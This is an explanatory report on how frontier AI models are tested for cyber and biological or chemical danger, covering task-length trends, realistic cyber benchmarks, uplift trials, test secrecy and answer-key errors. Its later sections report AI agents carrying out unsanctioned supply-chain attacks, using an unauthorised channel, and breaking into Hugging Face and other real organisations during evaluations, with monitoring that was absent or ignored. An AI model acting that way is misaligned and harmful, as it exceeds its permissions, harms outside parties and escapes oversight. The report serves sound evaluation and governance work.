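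UK AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself. For each narrow task, it records how long a human expert takes, or asks experts to estimate the time. It then runs the models on the tasks and works out the task length at which each would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

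The measurements are least reliable for the best models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the suite. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the limit for the ranges. It says that without this limit, success rates are too high to calculate a task length. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

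The AI industry interprets the trend more calmly. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by six large AI developers, told a House subcommittee that recent cyber gains followed a long-standing trend (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He cited a forecast that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% in early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which he called only slightly above the projection. However, six points can be a big difference near the top of a scale. The model failed 7% of the tasks, about half the predicted 13%. His evidence also concerns general programming and finding flaws, whereas UK AISI measured cyber tasks directly. His argument that the improvement should not have surprised officials is stronger, because even the slower of UK AISI's two trends would have produced it within a few years.

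### Replacing the old tests

By mid-2026 several companies were building harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* names Wiz, Vals AI and Irregular, a testing company that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Irregular's benchmark, released in June, uses real systems, including phones, routers and databases. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw in these systems or tells the model where to look. Some challenges use older software with a publicly known flaw, and Irregular labels those challenges separately because they measure a different skill.

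Each challenge fixes three things:

- the environment, such as a particular phone with its normal protections
- the objective, such as reading a protected file
- the configuration, which covers the model's starting access, tools, information and budget

The model chooses its own route, and a hidden flag proves that it reached the objective. Unlike in the older tests, a model can't succeed simply by remembering a published solution, and the target has many of the defences that people rely on. Testers also place markers inside the system to detect partial progress, and experts examine attempts that a program can't interpret.

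The drawback of this realism is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts difficulty from factors such as the software's complexity and how closely security researchers have already examined it. It then sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and compares its predictions with the models' results.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

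| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is clear, but the difficulty bands don't reliably match how hard the challenges are for models. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that a single prediction may be wrong and that testers should look at the whole suite. Here whole bands are out of order, so it would be risky to rely on the Elite band, which has only seven challenges, to show what models can't yet do.

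Real systems also change. Once somebody publishes a flaw, finding it no longer shows that a model can discover new flaws, and once the manufacturer repairs it, models can no longer exploit it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. A government that wanted to track a long-term trend would have to keep old models available and rerun them alongside each new one. It would also need a way to handle previously unknown flaws that its tests uncovered. Irregular and OpenAI both report such flaws to the affected software makers.

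### From a simulated network to a real one

UK AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first complete runs only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone had already gained access for it. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its ranges had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalise a model for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

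A small risk of detection at each step can greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has an independent 2% chance of setting off an alarm that defenders act on in time. A model that can complete every step would then finish without being stopped about 52% of the time (0.98³²). At 10% per step, that falls to about 3% (0.9³²). A perfect score on an undefended range doesn't show how often a model would be detected, so its success rate against active defenders could fall between these figures or outside them.

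Evidence suggests that avoiding detection is the harder skill. In Irregular's short tasks, Astra's average success rate was 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% at evasion, where Sol's was 51%. The three groups contain only 22 tasks in total, so this evidence is thin, but it covers a skill that undefended ranges don't test. Detection is still only a planned extension of FrontierCyber. UK AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, and some newer academic ranges already include decoy machines and defensive software.

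Ranges also differ from real networks because their designers make sure that at least one route to the goal exists, so a model is right to keep trying. A real hospital may have no route from the stolen account to the backups, or a dozen that no designer thought of. Some hospitals are probably easier to attack than the ranges. Meserole told the subcommittee that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government often have weak defences and outdated systems, and that skilled attackers may previously have thought them not worth the effort. A model's success on an undefended range is therefore more alarming for these operators than for a bank.

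A model's success rate also affects the cost of an attack. An attacker who can keep retrying pays for about 3.3 attempts per success if the model succeeds 30% of the time, and about 1.7 if it succeeds 60% of the time. Irregular estimated that a success with Astra cost roughly a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the next tests should measure how much effort and money a long attack requires. He also said that current tests were very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells attack testing, so he has an interest in that view, but UK AISI's account of its own ranges supports much of it.

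An agency also has to consider who can access the model. UK AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. In July 2026, after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI reported that the gap had narrowed. A developer can restrict access to a closed model, but an agency can use that model's range result and the length of the gap to estimate when anyone may be able to download a model with similar ability.

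### Attacks that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the testers tell the model to attack and measure how far it gets. To find out whether a model attacks without being told to, they have to give it some other job, or a job with clear limits, and watch what it does. A model that scores high on the first kind of test won't necessarily behave badly in the second. A capability test has to elicit the model's best possible performance, while a test of unrequested action needs conditions close to ordinary use.

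In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. Astra may have been more inclined to overstep its instructions, or it may have been better at completing attacks that earlier models had attempted unsuccessfully. To separate these explanations, testers would have to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

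OpenAI's test gave a more reassuring answer. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding computer systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Both findings can be true because the situations were different. OpenAI cautions in the system card that a model with no failures in one setting may still be unreliable in others. The difference between settings also affects the testers' own safety. AISI disclosed that during one UK AISI evaluation in July, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

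### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

OpenAI sorts its models by cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention
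- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

Earlier models, including Sol, had reached only High, the level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it declared that Astra had reached Critical. Its August response followed the rule described in the previous section, which requires action unless the evidence puts the model below the threshold.

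OpenAI had already retired the puzzles and known-flaw tests that it used for the High level, because models scored too well on them. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI questioned that score because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to take control. ExploitBench gave this full credit, but a benchmark that checked for the intended flaw would not have. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

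The most direct evidence came from two longer trials, one against a widely used browser and one against a widely used operating system. Experts set the goal and supervised for safety, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's security features. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control within 12 hours.

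Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference may be due partly to the time, helper agents and source code that OpenAI supplied, and partly to the choice of targets. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, the testers had switched off a protection that is normally on, so Astra's success there was not a complete break-in.

Neither result settles whether Astra meets the definition. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. The system card gives no pass mark for any of the cyber benchmarks, so OpenAI's staff had to judge whether the evidence as a whole was enough. They chose the more cautious label, which obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards before release. OpenAI itself had written the definition, run most of the tests and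 decided what followed from them. Two days later it began releasing Astra, having concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for Sol. The company's other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one in twelve.

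## How biological and chemical benchmarks are built, and what they miss

Every biological or chemical test is a proxy, meaning it measures something safer that the designer hopes will rise and fall with the danger. A cyber tester can let a model take over a copy of a company network and then reset the copy, but an agency that asked volunteers to make a dangerous virus or nerve agent, to see how much a model helped, would risk killing people and could breach the treaties that ban such weapons. If the volunteers succeeded, the agency would also have created a working method for making the weapon.

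A proxy leaves out part of the real thing. This table lists tests from the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive and most realistic.

| Test | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model picks an answer about facts | Whether the model can apply the facts |
| Troubleshooting questions | The model works out why an experiment failed | The person who has to ask the question and act on the answer |
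| Agent tasks | The model does a piece of design or analysis by itself, using software | Laboratory work |
| Trials at a computer | People answer questions or write plans, with or without AI | Laboratory work |
| Trials in a laboratory | People work on harmless substitutes, with or without AI | Dangerous material, and the trouble of getting it |

### From textbook facts to troubleshooting

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) in 2024. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry, and the rest on computer security. Because anyone can download the questions, they wrote them about knowledge close to dangerous knowledge and left out the most sensitive details. They also meant the benchmark to test "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove hazardous knowledge while keeping the rest.

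Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A score of 70% means that a model can answer about 60% of the questions without guessing, if it guesses at random on the rest (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70). Even a perfect score would show only that the model has facts a student could find in a good library. The format also differs from laboratory work, where a person stuck on a problem seldom has a list of four explanations that includes the correct one.

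WMDP covers chemistry less than biology, although the newer DualChem benchmark covers it separately. Chemistry also needs its own threat models. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so an attacker needs enough of it to reach every victim. The obstacle may be buying controlled ingredients or handling a large batch safely, and questions about chemical reactions wouldn't test either.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues released in 2025, comes closer to what someone working in a laboratory would ask. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology, and many include an image. For each question, the model has to judge several statements and gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. With five statements, guessing would succeed on average once in 32 attempts.

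The test's builders also gave virologists questions that matched their own specialties. With internet access, the virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, describes the same result as o3 outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields.

The all-or-nothing scoring may make the gap look wider than it is. Suppose every question had five statements, and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That expert would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time would score 0.85⁵, or about 44%. An 11-point advantage on each statement would double the final score. The strict rule makes sense if one wrong step ruins an experiment, but less sense if the experimenter can try again.

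### Tasks for AI agents

An agent task gives the model files, software and a goal, and leaves it to work through the steps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave human beginners the sequences of 17 DNA fragments, as part of a longer trial, and asked them to pick the ones that would join into two given targets. An agent could attempt the same task with sequence-analysis software, and a program could check its answer, so a tester could repeat the task hundreds of times at little cost.

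In the trial, the general-purpose models of mid-2025 often proposed wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that specialised systems have since appeared, such as Biomni Lab, which makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory protocols.

Agent tasks are a good way to test whether a model can replace a specialist for work done at a computer. They can't show whether anyone could carry out the model's design in a laboratory. A program can confirm that a design is correct on paper, but finding out whether it works usually takes a laboratory experiment, which nobody should run on a dangerous design. Benchmark builders can use harmless targets instead, on the assumption that the skill carries over to dangerous ones.

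### Trials at a computer

A trial with human participants measures uplift directly because it includes the person who has to ask the questions and judge the answers. In the cheaper version, participants work only at a computer. The website OpenTrain reproduces the summary of one such trial, which gave beginners up to 13 hours for the longest biology problems. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet.

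The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help, so testing a model alone can overstate what an untrained user gets from it. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

Like the study of virus protocols described earlier, this trial measured only written work. Neither tested whether beginners could do the laboratory work.

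### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested this in the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. From June to August 2025, they ran 39 four-hour sessions in a working biology laboratory for 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

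The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing virus particles. Participants also had to show that they could measure small volumes of liquid accurately and, at the end, measure genetic material.

Participants received objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole heads, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but no authority over the study's design.

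Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant across all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant only among those who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, so AI seems to have helped people start and make progress even when they didn't finish.

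### What nine completions can rule out

Nine successes are too few to measure an effect precisely. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in its article *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of three separate chances, so few people complete them all, and one or two lucky participants can change the result.

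The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. But the result counts against the most alarming possibility, that the models enabled most beginners to finish, because the trial would easily have detected an effect that large.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a rate of roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this one had, for a 90% chance of detecting the smaller rise.

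After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. This analysis uses more of the data than the comparison of completions does, but the researchers had not planned it in advance, which is a reason to give it less weight.

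The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. In the same statistical model, the estimated improvement for the actual three-task sequence was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial gives no sign that the gains multiply across tasks. If they did, and the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all three would be nearly three times as high (1.42³ ≈ 2.86). Neither 1.42 nor 1.32 is an estimate of how much AI raises the risk of an attack.

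### Wrong advice from models that have since improved

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work relied on older models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones. An agency could hardly repeat the trial for each new model, because participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total.

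Whether the result still holds depends on why AI helped so little. Beginners may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work. A better chatbot would do little to fix that. Or the models may have given bad advice, which newer models might not do.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) supports the second explanation. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Its accuracy rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In one case, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. SecureBio helped to build the VCT, so it has some stake in the view that such answers matter.

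The reanalysis makes it risky to use the 2025 trial as reassurance about current models. It doesn't show that beginners would now succeed, because a person can receive correct advice and still contaminate the cells. But it suggests a cheaper way to keep an expensive trial useful. An agency could run a laboratory trial every few years, keep the conversations, and put the same questions to each new model. If the advice had improved greatly, the agency could pay for another trial.

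### Does a high score on questions indicate real danger?

The laboratory trial is the best evidence for doubting these benchmarks. Participants could use o3, the model that had outperformed 94% of the virologists, but only about one in twenty finished. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

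Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

An attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of it. Hong and colleagues caution that their results can't show that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

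However, the trial imposed limits that an attacker could ignore. Participants had at most 156 hours, could not study at home or ask another person for help, and had only four hours of training in using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could comment on pictures of their work. The researchers had also expected that keeping cells alive would depend on know-how that people normally get from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it.

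The trial is also weak evidence about people with laboratory training, who know the vocabulary and can recognise bad advice. Practical troubleshooting may be the skill they lack, and the VCT measures it fairly directly. Hong and colleagues mention this difference in expertise as a possible reason AI has done better in demonstrations with trained scientists than in their trial.

Question scores are therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that can't answer troubleshooting questions, even after good elicitation, is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. A model that answers them well might help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who is using it. Now that models outscore specialists, an agency has to use slower tests with human participants.

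### Running a fair uplift study

The results of tests with people are not always published. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed, six of them mainly about biology, had a median of 110 participants. The researchers had published nine of the studies and did not expect to publish three others because of commercial or security concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Hong and another member of the laboratory trial's team also worked on the interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

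Nine problems came up in the interviews. Most of them also occur in medical or economic trials, and AI makes them worse. Paskov and colleagues consider one problem specific to AI, which is that the treatment can change during the study. A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas patients in a drug trial get the same pill throughout.

The laboratory trial ran into several of the nine:

| Problem | What happened in the laboratory trial | Remedy from the interviews |
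|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Participants got new models partway through | Fixed versions of the model |
| The control group can use AI | Researchers blocked it, but 4 of 76 people reported occasional use | Shared rules for control groups |
| People differ in their skill with AI | Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens | Bringing everyone to a similar level |
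| The two groups influence each other | The groups worked in separate areas and could not use messaging apps | Planned limits on contact |

Participants also inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot. People who expect AI to help may try harder, and people who have to work without it may give up sooner.

Choosing a control group is becoming harder as search engines and office software build in AI, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose that 6% of beginners finish a task without AI, 9% finish with a model that anyone can already download, and 10% finish with a new model that its developer wants to release. The new model adds four percentage points compared with no AI, but only one compared with the downloadable model. An official assessing how much danger AI has created needs the first figure, while an official deciding about this release needs the second.

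NIST's draft on evaluating uplift (SP 2400-801) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Two teams can now get different figures for the same model because they make different choices about how to test it. Agreed rules on control groups and fixed model versions would make results easier to compare.

### How Anthropic judges its own models

Developers already have to decide how much uplift is too much, and Anthropic's safety rules set two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers more capable attackers, such as teams with expert support, making new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

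Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind in May 2025, under earlier versions of the thresholds, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a trial conducted for the company, people who used the model to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as well as people with only the internet. The improvement was large, but it was measured on written plans. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold, and it applied stricter safeguards before release. It did rule out the higher threshold. OpenAI later reasoned similarly about Astra's cyber abilities.

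Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models from the same Opus 4 series, and AI did not raise their completion rate. This weakens the case that Opus 4 was dangerous when used by beginners, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious. The trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate, so a company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out serious uplift would still have had to add them. The trial would have given a company that waits for proof of uplift a reason to release the model without extra safeguards.

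The trial is almost no help in assessing CB-2, because its participants were beginners following a known procedure, while CB-2 concerns skilled teams attempting something new. Few people have the skills to take part in a trial for CB-2, and testers can't write an answer key for a problem that nobody has solved. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on the opinions of experts who have worked with the model, and those experts may disagree.

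Outsiders can't easily check either judgement. Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift studies often omit key details of their methods because of safety concerns, citing one of Anthropic's reports as an example.

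## Keeping a test secret, current and safe to run

Researchers often leave details out of published biology studies to avoid helping an attacker. Test designers worry that their questions could also help an attacker, and they have to guard against contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data.

### Why designers keep items secret

A benchmark can be contaminated without anyone cheating, because developers train models on huge collections of text and code from the internet, where public benchmarks are posted. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, where anyone can also read the human programmers' solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic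 and Google, about every problem in the set. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the problem, in at least some cases.

A model can also benefit from contamination without memorising an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the marking program required a detail missing from the problem description. The model's written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which mentioned that detail. Cyber tests that use published flaws have the same weakness. An agency that relies on a contaminated test may raise a false alarm, or conclude that models are improving faster than they are.

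The other reason for secrecy is that the answers to a good test of a dangerous skill could help someone learn it. The answer to a question about why a batch of virus failed to grow is troubleshooting advice, and a few hundred such answers could amount to a manual. Even without the answers, a reader would learn from the questions which steps specialists think are holding attackers back.

If the builder keeps test items secret only to prevent contamination, it can publish them once the test is out of use, and outsiders can then check the old results. It can never publish items that contain dangerous instructions, because those remain dangerous after the test is retired.

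### Who can still check the work

Designers can protect items in several ways, and the stronger protections generally leave fewer people able to check the test.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect the items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public items with a canary string, a unique marker that developers can filter out of training data | Anyone | Some developers may not filter, and copies may lack the marker |
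| A public sample and a held-out set | Anyone for the sample, the builder for the rest | The sample may be better than the rest |
| Held-out items that the evaluator runs on its own machines | The evaluator | The developer can't see why its model failed |
| Classified items | People with security clearance | Few experts have clearance |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 12 of the 338 problems are public. Outsiders can read a model's attempts at those 12 and see how Epoch sets up and marks the test, but they have to trust Epoch on the other 326. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so the private problems aren't hidden from every developer.

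Keeping test questions secret does little good if the evaluator then sends them to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The evaluator can avoid this with an open-weight model by downloading it and running it on its own computers. For a closed model, the evaluator needs either a copy of the model or an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the questions.

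The United States is adding a classified process for frontier models, which Axios reported federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to establish. According to a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the process includes no parties with the technical expertise to catch errors. The proposal is for the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Their staff would need access to the test items, because they couldn't find errors in the answer key from the scores alone.

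### Errors in tests that people could inspect

Wrong answer keys are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI took unusual care over SWE-bench Verified, having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it chose the final 500. In the 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the marking program accepted only one way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked.

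The auditors chose problems that were difficult for the model, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They found errors in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. An observer could easily have concluded that progress in programming was slowing, when models were running out of problems they could pass.

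OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some errors could raise scores rather than lower them, because the checks were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. This may help explain how the best model scored 80.3% on a test with so many broken tasks.

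FrontierMath is a closer comparison for a government, because most of it is secret. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before use. Epoch AI then had some reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Together these make up 42% of the set, about eight times Epoch's first estimate of the error rate.

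Epoch did find the errors, so a secret test can still be corrected, but the work falls to whoever holds the items. A developer that suspects a marking error can't point to the question, and a specialist who would immediately notice a wrong answer never sees it. AI models now make errors much easier to find, as OpenAI also reports, but an agency can't paste classified items into a commercial chatbot, so it would need a strong model on its own secure computers.

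In a test for dangerous capabilities, an answer key that rejects correct answers makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a secret biology test has 40 questions, and the agency has agreed to act if a model scores 80%. If 12 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 70%, and the agency doesn't act. The agency could guard against this by paying a second group of cleared specialists to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key, and investigating every disagreement.

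### Paying for a test more than once

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, was meant to stay difficult for a long time. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch declared the section saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The corrected set has 43 problems, but Epoch normally excludes the two public ones from its scores, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41.

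The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in between. But these changes probably explain little of the rise. The early model's few successes may all have been on the 31 sound problems. If so, and if it would have solved the other 19 at the same rate with correct answer keys, it would have scored about 8%.

Other tests have become outdated about as quickly. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Slater, the security executive quoted earlier, told Axios that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless.

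A funder that pays for a benchmark only once is therefore likely to own an outdated one soon. If a test takes a year to build and can separate the best models for 14 months, the agency has to start building the next test two months after launch to avoid a gap. If it can do so for only eight months, the agency has to start on the next test four months before the first is ready. The agency also has to pay people to correct errors and to run some of the same models on both the old and new tests so that it can compare scores.

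A test made of unsolved problems still needs to be renewed. Epoch AI's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 open problems in mathematics, and a program checks each proof. Epoch AI cautions that the formal statements of the problems may still contain errors. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the open problems. Epoch AI lists solutions from elsewhere partly because later models may train on them.

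An agency could keep running a saturated test on weaker and open-weight models to see when they reach a level that only the leading models had reached before. The agency needs a harder test for the leading models.

### Four evaluators whose tests reached real systems

Harder cyber tests use more realistic systems and more persistent agents, and in 2026 several of them affected people outside the test.

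OpenAI ran the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of those observations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. After the July incident, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted its cyber tests.

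According to OpenAI, one of its agents first broke into an outside system on 9 July, when it took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and eventually ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

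OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also switched off its product safeguards, as testers often do.

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations while Anthropic was running its own tests in an environment supplied by Irregular, the private testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked the connections thoroughly enough beforehand or was monitoring the runs closely enough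 to notice.

The earliest case dates from April. Anthropic found it in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of 141,006 runs. Only six of those runs had reached a real organisation's systems, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

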